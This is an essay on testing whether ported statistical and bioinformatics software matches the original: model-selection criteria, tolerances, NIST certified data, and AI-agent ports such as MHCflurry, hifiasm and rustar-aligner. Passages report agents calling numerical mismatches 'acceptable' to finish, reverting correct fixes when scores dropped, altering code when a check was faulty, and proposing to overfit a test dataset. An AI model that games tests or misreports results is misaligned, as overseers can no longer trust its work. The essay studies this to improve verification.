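With 1,000 observations the two steps cost 2.016 and 2.020, so a test on a long series would almost never detect the difference.

The formulas in Hyndman and Khandakar's article do not count the variance as a parameter, but the software does. Their ARIMA model for electricity has two autoregressive coefficients, two moving-average coefficients and a constant. With a log-likelihood of −283.34, these five parameters would give an AIC of 576.68, but the printed value of 578.67 requires six. The ets output for the same series also matches only if the variance is counted, although in 2008 ets printed values that match only if it is not. An agent could therefore get different answers for a short series depending on whether it works from the article, the current code or old saved results.

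A search that minimizes AICc also needs a guard against models with too many parameters. For n observations and k parameters, the denominator in AICc is n − k − 1, which is zero when k = n − 1 and negative when k is larger. With 12 observations and 12 parameters, the penalty is −288, so an unguarded search would choose a model that is far too large. The change log for CRAN's *forecast 9.0.2* records that auto.arima has limited the model's orders to less than a third of the length of the data since version 3.17.

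### Choosing n

Differencing a series once removes one observation, and differencing monthly data by season removes twelve. The printed criteria for the electricity model show that auto.arima uses the reduced number of observations. The model's BIC of 590.61 matches 54 observations, while 55 would give 590.72.

The gap is small here but grows quickly in short series. If a port used 11 observations instead of 12 in the example above, adding a fourth parameter would raise the penalty by 5.24 instead of 4.71, so an improvement of 5 would no longer justify adding it.

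Grouped data allow more disagreement about n, the sample size used in BIC. If 20 patients each have 10 measurements, n could be 200 or 20. BIC's penalty per parameter is 5.30 when n is 200 and 3.00 when n is 20, so a parameter that lowers −2 log L by 4 stays in the model only if n is the number of patients. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because measurements from the same patient resemble each other, and the 200 measurements therefore carry less information than 200 independent ones would.

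### Approximate and restricted likelihoods

An exact likelihood for a time series includes the probability of the first observation. The *conditional sum of squares*, an approximation that is faster to compute, scores each later value given the ones before it and omits the probability of the starting values. For a first-order autoregressive model with coefficient φ, the omitted part of −2 log L includes −log(1 − φ²). This term is zero when φ is 0 and 1.02 when φ is 0.8, so it doesn't cancel when models are compared.

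R's auto.arima uses both methods. According to Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Functions for Time Series and Linear Models*, it uses the approximation during its search if a series has more than 150 observations or a seasonal period longer than 12, then refits the chosen model by maximum likelihood. A port could pass every test on 100 months of data without running the approximate code. If the port used the exact likelihood throughout, it could select a different model from R, and the final fit would still look normal.

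Restricted maximum likelihood is common in models for grouped data. To estimate the error variance in an ordinary regression, full maximum likelihood divides the residual sum of squares by n, while the restricted version divides it by n minus the number of coefficients. The usual restricted likelihood also includes a term that depends on the predictors' units. Converting a height predictor from metres to centimetres adds 9.21 to −2 log L but leaves the predictions unchanged. Criteria based on restricted likelihoods therefore can't fairly compare models with different predictors, and a port that uses them where the original used full likelihood may select a different model.

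The table assumes that one program compares models on the same data.

| Difference between programs | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a constant that depends only on n | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Counting the error variance | Cancels | Can change the choice | Cancels |
| Using another n in the penalty | No effect | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Approximate instead of exact likelihood | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
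| Restricted instead of full likelihood | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |

### How auto.arima searches

An ARIMA model has p autoregressive terms, d rounds of differencing and q moving-average terms. A seasonal model adds P, D and Q, the corresponding numbers for seasonal lags. With R's default limits and the differencing fixed, there are 324 combinations of p, q, P and Q, or 648 with and without a constant. Fitting them all is slow, so auto.arima searches step by step and considers at most 94 models by default.

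The function chooses the differencing orders first. It chooses the seasonal order, D, by measuring the strength of the seasonal pattern, then chooses the non-seasonal order, d, by testing the series repeatedly and differencing it again after each significant result. It can't use AIC for this because likelihoods of differently differenced data aren't comparable.

Next it fits four starting models. For seasonal data, the first has p and q of 2 and P and Q of 1, the second has no autoregressive or moving-average terms, the third has one seasonal and one non-seasonal autoregressive term, and the fourth has one seasonal and one non-seasonal moving-average term. The best of these becomes the current model. The function then tries neighbouring models, which change p, q, P or Q by one, change both p and q or both P and Q by one, or add or remove the constant. Whenever a neighbour scores better, it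 becomes the current model and the function searches its neighbours. The search ends when no neighbour is better.

auto.arima moves to a neighbouring model as soon as it finds an improvement, so the order in which it tries the neighbours matters. A port that tried them all before moving to the best could select a different final model. The phrase "both vary by ±1" is ambiguous. A model has up to 13 neighbours if p and q must rise or fall together, and likewise P and Q, but up to 17 if one can rise while the other falls. The 2008 description gave 13, and the updated edition gives 17 in otherwise identical words.

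### Small differences, different forecasts

A model search uses a continuous criterion to make discrete choices, so a small numerical error can change which model it selects. Suppose a series ends at 100 and two candidate models have AICc values of 300.001 and 300.003. The first, which has the better score, includes an upward drift of 2 per month, and the second has no drift. If the port's optimiser stops 0.002 short of the first model's peak log-likelihood, that model's AICc rises by 0.004 and the search selects the second model instead. The forecast for next month then changes from 102 to 100, and the forecast for two years ahead changes from 148 to 100.

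The new current model has different neighbours, so the search may finish at a model that the original program never tried. The ets function fits every suitable model and compares them all, so a near-tie can change its final choice but not which models it tries.

Optimiser failures also affect which model is chosen. If R's optimiser reports an error while fitting a model, auto.arima rejects that model, on the assumption that a model so hard to fit probably doesn't suit the data. A port with a more reliable optimiser could fit the same model successfully and choose it. The function also rejects models that are too close to instability, which it judges by whether the smallest root calculated from the coefficients has an absolute value below 1.001. A port can therefore accept a model that R rejects, even when their estimates agree to three decimal places.

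For the same 113 quarters of British car production, the 2008 version of R's auto.arima chose a model with one ordinary difference and no seasonal one. Hyndman and Khandakar's updated edition, which uses version 8.23.0, reports a model with one seasonal difference and no ordinary one. Between the two, CRAN lists a switch from AIC to AICc in version 3.17, a new method of choosing D in 8.3 and changes to the stepwise search in 8.5. An agent that correctly implemented the 2008 article would therefore fail a conformance test against the current package.

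The change log also records a silent error made by human programmers. Version 3.23 introduced a bug that made auto.arima return the model with no terms about half the time. That model forecasts the same value for every future date.

### Google's conversion of the forecast package

*Lessons learned from building an agent to convert the R Forecast Package* (Novakovska, Kashkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud team's agent pipeline for translating the package's R and C++ code into JAX, a Python-based system for heavy computation on graphics processors and Google's own AI chips. The team ran it on auto.arima, ETS and TBATS. TBATS is a form of exponential smoothing for series with several seasonal cycles, such as hourly electricity demand with daily and weekly patterns.

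The team wanted users to have exactly the same experience as in R, with model selection, fitting and forecasting all running in JAX. They recorded the problems they ran into in a *skills file*, a set of instructions for other agents to read before attempting a similar conversion. They expect such files to improve with each project and to let a package's maintainers manage a conversion with little outside help.

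The published abstract by Novakovska and colleagues, accepted for the 2026 International Symposium on Forecasting, contains no figures for agreement with R and no examples of failures. It is evidence that the team built the pipeline, but not that the converted functions choose the same models as the originals. Two functions with identical interfaces can still count parameters differently, and so may choose different models. Novakovska and colleagues describe achieving parity with the original as an especially laborious part of earlier conversions to Python.

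These three functions are a hard test for a JAX port. By default, JAX calculates in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 579, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.00006 apart, and the errors in a long sum can be much larger than that. Rounding alone could then decide the near-ties that R resolves in double precision. TBATS adds another risk because it uses AIC to decide whether to transform the data. Taking logarithms makes the model's errors look much smaller, so the likelihood needs a correction for the change of scale, much like the sum of log|rₜ| in ets. R's developers fixed the AIC calculation for this family of models in version 3.16.

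*The Nixtlaverse* (2026) describes StatsForecast, a Python library whose automatic exponential smoothing follows the same selection framework as R's. Comparing all three programs could help locate a discrepancy, although two of them may agree only because they share a convention.

### Testing the parts separately

If a tester runs both automatic searches and compares only the forecasts, a mismatch could come from almost any of the steps above. Matching forecasts are weak evidence that the programs are equivalent, because two programs with different criteria will usually choose the same model when one is clearly best.

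It is better to start without search or optimisation. The tester gives both programs the same model and parameter values, using R's sign convention for the moving-average terms, and compares the log-likelihoods. R's Arima and ets functions make this easy because they can apply a fitted model to data without re-estimating it. Any difference beyond rounding must then come from the formula, the starting values or a dropped constant.

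The one-step forecasts are worth comparing at the same time. In a model with a damped trend, each step adds a smaller share of the trend than the one before. One sentence in Hyndman and Khandakar leaves the damping out of the one-step forecast, but the equation below that sentence includes it. With a level of 100, a trend of 10 and a damping factor of 0.8, the sentence gives a forecast of 110 and the equation gives 108. The equation is right, but R's forecast package also omitted the damping at the first step until version 5.7.

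Next, the tester fixes the orders and the constant so that both programs estimate the same model. If the log-likelihoods differ, each program can compute the log-likelihood at the other's estimates to show which optimiser found the higher point. A port that finds a higher likelihood than R is not necessarily wrong, but it may later select different models.

The tester should check the parameter count k and n separately, even if the program doesn't report them. Adding 2 log L to the AIC and halving the result gives k. For the electricity model, that is (578.67 − 566.68)/2, or 6 after rounding. Adding 2 log L to the BIC, dividing by k and taking the exponential gives n, which is 54 for this model. The tester can then calculate AICc by hand and compare it with both programs' values.

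Comparing the searches makes sense only after that. The tester should set the criterion explicitly, because defaults have changed, and record the version of the reference package. Hyndman and colleagues document options in auto.arima that print every model it considers, turn off the approximation and replace the stepwise search with a fuller one. If the two programs agree in the fuller search but not in the stepwise one, the fault is probably in how the stepwise search moves between models, not in how the models are scored.

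The test data should include a series of about a dozen observations, where counting the variance as a parameter matters most, and one of more than 150, where the approximation starts. For each series, the tester should also score R's best model and the port's choice in R and record the gap. If the port's model is 0.001 worse, the port probably just resolved a near-tie differently, but a model 5 points worse means the port has a fault.

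## How close the new numbers must be to the old

A test that compares floating-point results needs a tolerance tight enough to catch wrong ports but loose enough to allow for rounding. If correct ports fail, people soon stop taking failures seriously. The right tolerance depends on the quantity being compared, the data and the algorithm, so one that suits one test can be useless in another.

### Absolute and relative tolerances

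An *absolute* tolerance limits the difference between two results, and a *relative* tolerance limits the difference as a fraction of the reference value. The usual rule combines them. If a is the port's result and b is the reference value, the test passes when

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

The allclose function in NumPy applies this rule to every pair of values in two arrays. By default, rtol is 0.00001 and atol is 0.00000001. For a reference value of 1,000, the rule allows a difference of about 0.01, nearly all of it from the relative part. For a reference value of 0.000001, the absolute part dominates, so the port's value can differ by 1%.

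A looser atol leaves small numbers almost unchecked. Suppose atol is 0.000001, the correct p-value is 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the port returns 4 × 10⁻⁸. The difference is 3.7 × 10⁻⁸, well within the tolerance, so the port passes with a p-value about 13 times the correct value. It would also pass if it returned zero. In a genetic study that tests ten million variants, a common correction requires a p-value below 0.05 divided by ten million, or 5 × 10⁻⁹. The port would therefore miss a variant that the original program reports.

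A simple porting mistake can turn a very small probability into zero. The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 9 is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, and R can calculate it directly. A port that instead subtracts the probability of a value below 9 from 1 gets zero, because the probability being subtracted rounds to 1 in double precision.

Setting atol to zero solves the problem for p-values but fails when the right answer is zero, because any error then has an infinite relative size. Gould (2001), in *Statistical software certification*, encountered this problem while writing a test for an add-on command for Stata, a commercial statistics package. On one extreme dataset, the command displayed a statistic as zero but had calculated about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, so Gould's test required a value below 10⁻²⁹. It makes sense to choose atol separately for each output and leave it at zero for p-values.

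The rule is also asymmetric because it treats b as the reference, as NumPy's documentation notes. With an rtol of 0.1 and an atol of zero, 100 passes against a reference value of 111, but 111 fails against a reference value of 100. The asymmetry hardly matters when rtol is one part in a million.

A hand-written test can overlook a missing result. If it reports a failure only when the difference is greater than the tolerance, it passes when the port returns "not a number", because that comparison is false. The test should instead pass only when the difference is within the tolerance.

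### Counting correct digits

Numerical analysts often report agreement as a *log relative error* (LRE), which is roughly the number of correct significant digits. For a result a and a reference value r,

LRE = −log₁₀(|a − r| / |r|)

A Stata test file contains an example from Longley's 1967 dataset of 16 observations. The certified value of one regression coefficient is 15.0618722713733. If a port returns 15.0619, the difference is about 0.0000277 and the relative error is 0.00000184, so the log relative error (LRE) is 5.7. A relative tolerance of one in a million, with no absolute tolerance, requires an LRE of at least 6, so this port would narrowly fail.

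LRE measures how close a result is to the correct value, not how many of its digits match. If the correct value is 1.00000, a result of 0.99999 differs from it at every digit but has an LRE of 5.

An absolute tolerance is a poor choice for a whole list of coefficients. The intercept in the same dataset is about −3,482,259, so a tolerance of 0.01 would require more than eight correct digits in the intercept but only about three in the coefficient of 15.06.

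### Certified values and software audits

The certified value comes from the *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in 1997 after statisticians and industrial users raised concerns about the accuracy of statistical software. It offers 58 datasets for basic summary statistics, analysis of variance, and linear and nonlinear regression. For the linear methods, NIST ran simple algorithms with 500 digits of precision so that floating-point rounding didn't affect the answers. The nonlinear values are the best available solutions, each confirmed by at least two algorithms and software packages.

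These certified values don't depend on the original implementation, so if a port disagrees with it, they show which is closer to the truth. For other data, a tester can make a similar reference by calculating the answer in higher precision and rounding it. Higham's *How and How Not to Compute a Relative Error* describes this method as usually adequate for testing algorithms.

Some of the datasets expose formulas that are algebraically correct but inaccurate in floating point. NIST ranks its datasets for summary statistics by how many leading digits all the observations share. The hardest has 1,001 values close to 10,000,000.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A common shortcut computes the variance from the sum of the squared observations minus 1/n times the square of their total. For this dataset the subtraction should leave 10, but the sum of squares is about 10¹⁷, where neighbouring double-precision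 numbers are 16 apart. The shortcut therefore returns rounding error, which can be negative. Subtracting the mean from each observation before squaring avoids the problem.

Commercial packages had faults of this kind in the 1990s. *The Numerical Reliability of Econometric Software* (Vinod and McCullough, 1999) found serious flaws in some packages and concluded that users couldn't safely assume their software was accurate. McCullough also reviewed EViews, LIMDEP, SHAZAM and TSP that year, and SHAZAM's developers responded by improving their variance algorithm and modifying their random number generator.

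Modern packages do well on most of the datasets. Stata published scores for version 18 in April 2023, giving the lowest LRE among each model's coefficients and standard errors. These are some of its results for linear regression:

| Dataset | Model | Coefficients | Standard errors | Residual sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norris | Straight line | 12.8 | 13.5 | 13.3 |
| Longley | Six predictors | 12.1 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
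| Wampler-3 | Fifth-degree polynomial | 6.5 | 10.8 | 14.1 |
| Wampler-5 | Fifth-degree polynomial | 6.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |

A low score can come from the way the computer stores the data rather than from a fault in the program. On the three hardest datasets for analysis of variance, Stata scored between 4.2 and 4.4, and its developers know of no double-precision package that has scored above 4.6. The data include values such as 1,000,000,000,000.4, which the computer stores as about 1,000,000,000,000.40002, losing much of the information before any calculation starts. When Stata's developers multiplied the data by ten, which made every value a whole number, the score rose to 15.

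### Conditioning

The Norris and Wampler scores come from the same regression command. They differ because a small error in the Wampler data, or in an early step of the calculation, causes a much larger error in the coefficients.

Vinod and McCullough (1999), in *Corrigenda*, give a small example. To fit a straight line with intercept a and slope b, a program has to solve two equations:

6a + 61.5b = 7.261

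61.5a + 630.55b = 74.5053

The solution is a slope of 0.457 and an intercept of −3.478. Rounding one number, 630.55, to 630.6 changes it by less than one part in ten thousand, but the slope falls to 0.356. This happens because solving the equations involves dividing by 6 × 630.55 − 61.5², or 3,783.30 − 3,782.25, which is 1.05. The rounding increases this divisor to 1.35.

A problem that magnifies small errors like this is *ill-conditioned*. Its *condition number* measures how much it can magnify them. Double precision holds about 16 digits, and a condition number of 1,000 can make the last three inaccurate.

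The loss also depends on the algorithm. Some regression programs solve equations like the two above, called the *normal equations*. Others use a *QR decomposition*, which works on the table of predictors directly. Forming the normal equations squares the condition number. If the predictors have a condition number of 1,000, QR keeps about 13 digits and the normal equations keep about 10. At a condition number of a million, QR keeps about 10 and the normal equations about 4. Two bug-free programs that use different methods can therefore agree to ten digits on one dataset and four on another. These figures are rough and assume that the model fits the data closely. QR loses more digits when the fit is poor.

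The Wampler datasets are ill-conditioned by design. NIST's *Wampler3* has 21 observations, and the correct coefficients on x through x⁵ are all exactly 1. The higher powers rise almost together, so their effects are hard to separate numerically. Errors in the coefficients largely cancel in the fitted curve, which is why Stata computes the residual sum of squares correctly to 14 digits but the least accurate coefficient to only six or seven.

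A single tolerance for a whole package can't cover this range. A relative tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ is reasonable for the Norris coefficients, but Stata itself would fail it on Wampler-5. Loosening it to 10⁻⁵ everywhere would pass Wampler-5, but would also accept a standard deviation calculated from 100,000 observations with the wrong divisor.

Ill-conditioning can also lead to differences that no tolerance should cover. On Filippelli, another NIST regression dataset, Stata treats the predictors as too similar to separate, so it drops two of them and sets their coefficients to zero. The resulting model still fits the data well. A port that kept all the predictors could be closer to NIST's certified answer and still fail a comparison with Stata's coefficients. The tester has to decide whether the port should also drop predictors.

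NIST's *STRD Background Information* (2018) warns that a dataset's difficulty depends on the algorithm, so a program can pass NIST's hard datasets and fail an easier one. Passing all of them doesn't guarantee correct results on a user's own data.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tester can estimate the smallest sensible tolerance by changing things that shouldn't affect the reference implementation's results, such as the order of the rows or the number of processor cores, and measuring how much the results differ. A port can't be expected to match the reference more closely than that. Gould fitted the same model to a dataset sorted in two ways, and the coefficients differed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

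The upper limit on the tolerance depends on the mistakes that the test is meant to catch. The tester can put a known mistake, such as a wrong divisor or a changed default, into a copy of the port and measure how far the result moves. If it moves less than the spread in results from reordering the rows, no tolerance will separate the mistake from the effect of reordering, and the test needs different data.

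Some outputs shouldn't be compared directly. When two possible splits in a decision tree are equally good, scikit-learn chooses between them at random, so two correct programs can grow different trees. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, instead checked that each of 4,110 splits was as good as the best one found by an exhaustive search.

4Cast Lab is a free forecasting application with its own JavaScript versions of standard statistical methods. Claude helped to write and run the scripts that checked them. Results with one correct answer had to match a certified value or a reference package to at least six significant digits. The one exception was Wampler-5, where the application reached 5.9 digits and the reference package reached 5.6. If Gogas had compared the application only with that package, the application could have failed even though it was more accurate.

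In about 2,500 comparisons, Gogas found 13 defects, nine in the application and four in the scripts it exports. A later simulation revealed another that the comparisons had missed.

### Stored reference values

Many projects, like expdpy, save the original program's results, because running it during every test is slow and requires everyone to install it. For polars-statistics, the Python library with a Rust core, R scripts generate data from a fixed random seed, run R's functions and store the results in data files or in the Rust code. The Rust tests then compare new results with the stored ones.

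The tolerances vary widely. The t-test statistics must match R to within 10⁻¹⁰, and most confidence limits for those tests to within 10⁻⁶. The p-value of Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, may differ by 0.01. That is strict enough for the example in the documentation, a table with counts of 3, 1, 1 and 3. Its p-value is 34/70, and leaving out any of the possible tables would change it by at least 1/70, or 0.014. With larger counts, leaving out a table can change the p-value by much less, and a correct p-value of 0.002 could come out as 0.011 and pass.

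The widest tolerances are for methods whose answers legitimately vary. Elastic net is a form of regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero using two kinds of penalty. polars-statistics allows a relative difference of 20% because programs differ in when they stop searching. In its test, R's three slopes are 1.4658, −1.9413 and 0.4016. Ridge regression, which uses only one of the penalties, gives 1.5357, −2.0012 and 0.4734 in the library's other test on the same data. All three are within 20% of the elastic net values, so a port that ran this ridge regression by mistake would pass on the slopes and fail only on the intercept.

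For median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute errors, the tolerance on an intercept of 2.6995 is 1.0. The stated reason, that several lines can fit equally well, is sound. But these lines all have the same sum of absolute errors, so a test could compare that sum to many digits. The same approach would work for elastic net, where a correct port's penalised error should be no higher than R's, apart from rounding.

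The number of digits stored also limits how strict a test can be. If the tester saves a standard error as 0.03178, rounding alone could put the saved value off by about one part in 6,000, so a tighter tolerance would be meaningless. Gould warns of the opposite mistake, "false precision", where a test requires 17 digits of a result because the program once printed 17. The test then fails on a new computer although nothing is wrong.

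Stata's developers often store Stata's own answers as test values once they have convinced themselves by other means that the answers are right. Gould says that such tests mainly show that results stay the same. Values from a separate program are better evidence for a port, but the two programs may follow different conventions. For one statistic, Gould's source gave 14,681.3 and the command returned 14,948.19, because the two estimated a variance differently. A tolerance of 2% would have hidden the difference.

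### Fixing the tolerance first

Setting the tolerance at 0.001 after seeing a difference of 0.0008 guarantees a pass, so it tests nothing. In the field report by Li and colleagues, contributors who didn't expect exact equality fixed their tolerances or other criteria before the evaluation. This matters with agents, according to the contributor of the RustQC case study, because the agent nearly always detected small numerical differences but tended to declare them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable" so that it could finish the task.

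Some trial and error is unavoidable because nobody knows in advance exactly how much rounding to expect. Methods with random results, such as neural networks, also need a different kind of rule from a digit count. Gogas set some of the limits for these methods after a pilot run, then used new random seeds for the final run. The neural network met the standard for equivalence in 12 of 15 comparisons, so Gogas described it only as "comparable" to the reference version.

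At Stata, Gould would start with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁴ and loosen it, perhaps to 10⁻¹³, if some computer failed the test. This also means changing a tolerance after seeing a result, but the starting limit is strict and somebody has to look at each failure. An agent with permission to edit the tolerance could make the same change without anyone noticing.

### MHCflurry

MHCflurry is a neural-network program that predicts which protein fragments, or *peptides*, a cell will display to the immune system. The prediction also depends on which variants, or *alleles*, of certain immune genes a person has. Between late January and mid-March 2026, Claude Code and Codex moved the program from TensorFlow to PyTorch, taking turns as author and reviewer. They changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files.

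The team compared the old and new versions on 315 combinations of alleles and peptides. Every predicted quantity had to agree within small relative and absolute tolerances, though Li and colleagues don't report how small. The new version loaded the old *trained weights*, the numbers that a neural network learns from data, which made the test much stricter. If the team had retrained the network, random differences in training would have changed the predictions, and the tolerances would have had to be looser.

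The abandoned attempt of early 2025 used the agent tool aider with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and produced one working component after a week and about 200 commits. In every attempt, the main obstacle was networks that looked the same but behaved differently, sometimes because of something as small as a different default for handling the edges of the input.

If the 315 cases were drawn at random, passing all of them would put a 95% upper limit of just under 1% on the port's failure rate. A port that is wrong on a proportion p of all cases has a (1 − p)³¹⁵ chance of passing all 315, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0095. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3/n after n passes and no failures, which here is 3/315. A port at that limit would still get about 9,500 predictions in a million wrong.

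The rule holds only if the cases are drawn independently and at random from those that users will run. The MHCflurry team chose its cases in advance as a small validation set. Combinations can also share an allele or a peptide, which makes them less independent. If the 315 were every pairing of 15 alleles with 21 peptides, for instance, the test would cover only 15 alleles, and the upper limit on the proportion of alleles with a fault would be about 18%. The agents were also trying to match the old results on these cases, so passing them was partly a condition for finishing. Agreement on a fresh random sample would be better evidence.

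Random sampling can still miss rare faults. One of the defects Gogas found, in how a decision tree separates two almost identical values, appeared in only one of 9,915 rows. A random sample of 315 rows would have about a 3% chance of including that row. To find such faults, a tester has to choose awkward cases deliberately, such as the shortest and longest peptides that MHCflurry accepts.

The tests also didn't cover training, because they used the old weights to check prediction. A mistake in the new training code would have no effect until somebody trained a new model.

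### hifiasm

Hifiasm, a program of about 178,000 lines of C and C++, assembles a genome by finding overlaps between long fragments of DNA, called *reads*. An OpenAI employee asked GPT-5.5 to make it faster without reducing quality. The test scored how well each assembly put the reads in order, rather than requiring byte-identical output as the HI.SIM project did.

The agent worked with a small synthetic dataset of 12 million DNA letters. The contributor then tested promising versions on a separate dataset of 200 million letters and rejected any whose ordering score differed from the original's by more than 10⁻¹². The separate dataset was useful because early suggestions had included fitting the size of data structures to the small dataset and doing fewer rounds of error correction. The best version passed and cut the running time from 816.9 to 612.0 seconds.

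On real human data from chromosome 20, the time fell from 734.8 to 626.6 seconds, but the results no longer matched exactly. The two versions' overlap counts differed by 43 out of 10.77 million, or about one in 250,000. In Li and colleagues, the contributor concludes that the assemblies were almost identical.

The tolerance of 10⁻¹² applied only to the ordering score. Reads can be in the right order and still contain wrong letters, and the agent had changed the code that corrects those errors. Hifiasm also tries to separate the two copies of each chromosome that a person inherits, and an ordering score might not reveal that it had mixed them up.

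The difference of 43 is hard to interpret. Overlap counts are whole numbers, so rounding could change them only by changing a decision the program makes. Running the original twice would show whether it reproduces its own count. Many more than 43 overlaps may also have changed, since a version that lost 5,000 overlaps and gained 5,043 others would show the same difference. Comparing the overlaps themselves would show how many changed.

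## Finding where the new program departs from the old

A failed comparison shows that the two programs disagree but not where the disagreement began, which may be thousands of steps before the output. To find the cause, testers run both programs side by side, sort the differences by type, and trace the unexplained ones back to the first step where the programs diverge.

### The side-by-side harness

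The tester first holds constant everything other than the port that could make the outputs differ. One example is rustar-aligner, a Rust port of STAR, a program that matches short RNA reads to places in a genome. Its developers compared it with one version of STAR, 2.7.11b. They gave both programs the same settings, the same 10,000 yeast reads and the same index, a set of files for looking up pieces of the genome quickly.

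Fixing the random seed isn't always enough. STAR picks at random among equally good matches when it writes one of its output files. As scverse's *Migrating from STAR* explains, a run on several processor threads gives each thread its own random number generator, so the pick for a read depends on which thread happens to handle it. A tester who wants a stable reference for that file has to run STAR on one thread. (scverse is the developer community that maintains the port.)

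After running both programs, the harness should compare the outputs field by field. Counting the differences in each field gives a first clue to the cause, while comparing whole files shows only whether they are identical. Matching records by name instead of line number also helps, because one extra line would otherwise make every later line look wrong.

Then the tester classifies the differences. Some are rounding, some are arbitrary choices between equally good answers, and some are deliberate improvements. The rest are faults, usually in the port but sometimes in the original or the harness. Li and colleagues describe a harness fault in HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA sequencing data. A check on whether reads came evenly from the two strands of DNA raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the reads. The agents responded by changing HelixForge, although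 the problem was in the check. Running the original against itself can catch some harness faults with little effort, because any difference must come from randomness or the harness.

After fixing a fault, the tester should keep the input that exposed it as a permanent test, stored with the original program's output. Otherwise a later change could bring the fault back unnoticed. scverse's *Contributing* describes a setup like this for rustar-aligner. The project keeps small synthetic and yeast datasets alongside the code, with scripts that compare the port's results with STAR's, and accepts a change only if it passes the automated checks.

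### Why intermediate values matter

Two faults can cancel each other out. Suppose a program scores an alignment by counting matching letters and subtracting penalties. For one read, the original counts 140 matches and subtracts 7, which gives 133. The port counts 142 and subtracts 9, which also gives 133, so a test of the final score passes. If an agent corrects the count, the score drops to 131 and the test fails. The correction looks like a new bug, so the agent will probably undo it. Comparing the count and the penalty separately reveals both faults.

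A single fault can also be missed in the final output when the program reports only the option it chose and not the scores. If the best location for a read scores 133 and the next best scores 120, a port that scores the best location at 130 still reports the right one. The fault changes the output only for reads whose top two locations have close scores, which may be rare, but comparing the scores would reveal it on almost any read.

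In *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics*, Henriksson describes tools for making such comparisons across a whole program. Henriksson's laboratory used Claude and Codex to translate bioinformatics software into Rust. In early attempts, the agents reordered conditions, chose number types that overflowed, replaced algorithms with simpler ones, and called the wrong one of several similar functions. Asking for a more literal translation didn't help with Claude and mostly wasn't enough with Codex.

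Henriksson therefore required each original function to become exactly one Rust function with the same logic, and had Claude write three tools to compare the pairs:

- CCC compares the code without running it. It checks which functions call which, and whether paired functions contain the same constants, types and logical conditions.
- tracehash records a *hash*, or short fingerprint, of each function's inputs and outputs while the programs run.
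- gdbtv runs the two programs in parallel debuggers, so that the user can step through them together.

If tracehash shows that a function returns different outputs in the two programs for the same input, the fault is in that function or in something it calls. If the programs call the function a different number of times, the fault is further up the call chain. The method works only for functions whose results depend only on their inputs. Even a change in the sixteenth digit produces a completely different hash, so to judge whether a difference is just rounding, the tester has to look at the values themselves, which tracehash can print for selected functions.

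### How rustar-aligner got past 90%

The rustar-aligner project stalled when about 90% of its results matched STAR's. Several layers of bugs remained, and fixing any one of them made the test results worse. The agent, Claude Code, would see the drop and revert the fix.

The developers solved this by letting the agent edit STAR as well. It added debugging output to both programs and followed individual reads through them until the values diverged. This separated the layers, so the bugs could be fixed one at a time. The developers also let the overall agreement fall temporarily. That would be reckless if the test score were the only evidence, but a trace can show that a step now matches STAR even while the final result is worse.

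One of the bugs was a ">=" where STAR has ">". Suppose a program examines three possible locations, with scores of 133, 128 and 133, and compares each new score with that of its current choice to decide whether to switch. With ">" it keeps the first location, and with ">=" it switches to the third. Even when a tie makes the two versions differ, the port returns a location that looks reasonable. According to Li and colleagues, the mistake was almost invisible in the output.

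Editing STAR solved another problem. Its source code contains sections for long reads that the compiler leaves out of the short-read program, and the agent kept basing decisions on them. When the agent edited one of these sections and STAR's output didn't change, it had to look elsewhere.

### What 99.8% agreement means

The final published agreement is 99.815% for single reads and 99.883% for paired reads, where the sequencer reads both ends of each fragment. Neither figure covers all 10,000 reads. The single-read figure leaves out the reads that neither program matched to the genome, about 10% of the total, and both figures leave out ties, where a read fits several places equally well and the programs picked different ones.

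scverse's *STAR compatibility* gives the counts. The two programs put 96.5% of the mapped single reads in the same position. After the developers excluded 299 ties, 8,611 of the remaining 8,627 reads matched, which leaves 16 that differed. They had confirmed that both programs found the same set of locations for each of these ties. For paired reads they excluded 475 results, but the stated criterion is weaker: the programs had to report the same mapping quality and the same number of locations. A fault that sent a read to the wrong place without changing those two numbers would count as a tie.

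The paired figures are also slightly inconsistent. The page lists 16,284 matches out of 16,306, which is 99.865%, but gives the rate as 99.883%. It also lists 99.865% as the result of an earlier stage of development, so the counts are probably out of date. The newer percentage implies 19 differences instead of 22. Before those two stages, the rate was 99.755%, or about 40 differences. Two fixes, one for shifted splice junctions and another for a recursion limit and an overflow, roughly halved that number.

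Some of the remaining differences are harmless. In one read, the programs place an extra letter at different points in a run of identical letters, which amounts to the same alignment. In four paired results, the port found a higher-scoring location than STAR. In one of these, the port's location has no mismatches, while STAR's has six. The developers decided to keep the better results.

scverse's migration guide states that with default settings the port now makes the same choice as STAR in a tie, so most of the excluded differences should have disappeared. The guide still quotes the tie-adjusted percentages, however, and a new comparison without exclusions would be more informative.

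A rate of 99.883% leaves 0.117% of results different, which would be about 218,000 reads in a dataset of 186 million, the size that RustQC processed in its main speed test. This figure is only illustrative. The rate comes from only 19 differences, so chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 130,000 to 340,000, and human data could behave quite differently from yeast. Whether 218,000 differences matter depends on where they fall. Spread evenly over 20,000 genes, they would come to 11 reads per gene out of an average of 9,300, but they could change a scientific result if they were concentrated in a few families of similar genes.

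### Faults that appeared downstream

The yeast comparison covered five fields: the position, the detailed match between read and genome, the mapping quality, the number of matching locations and a flag for properly paired reads. Errors in other fields could not affect the score, and the developers found some when they ran rustar-aligner inside nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used pipeline that passes the aligner's output to other programs.

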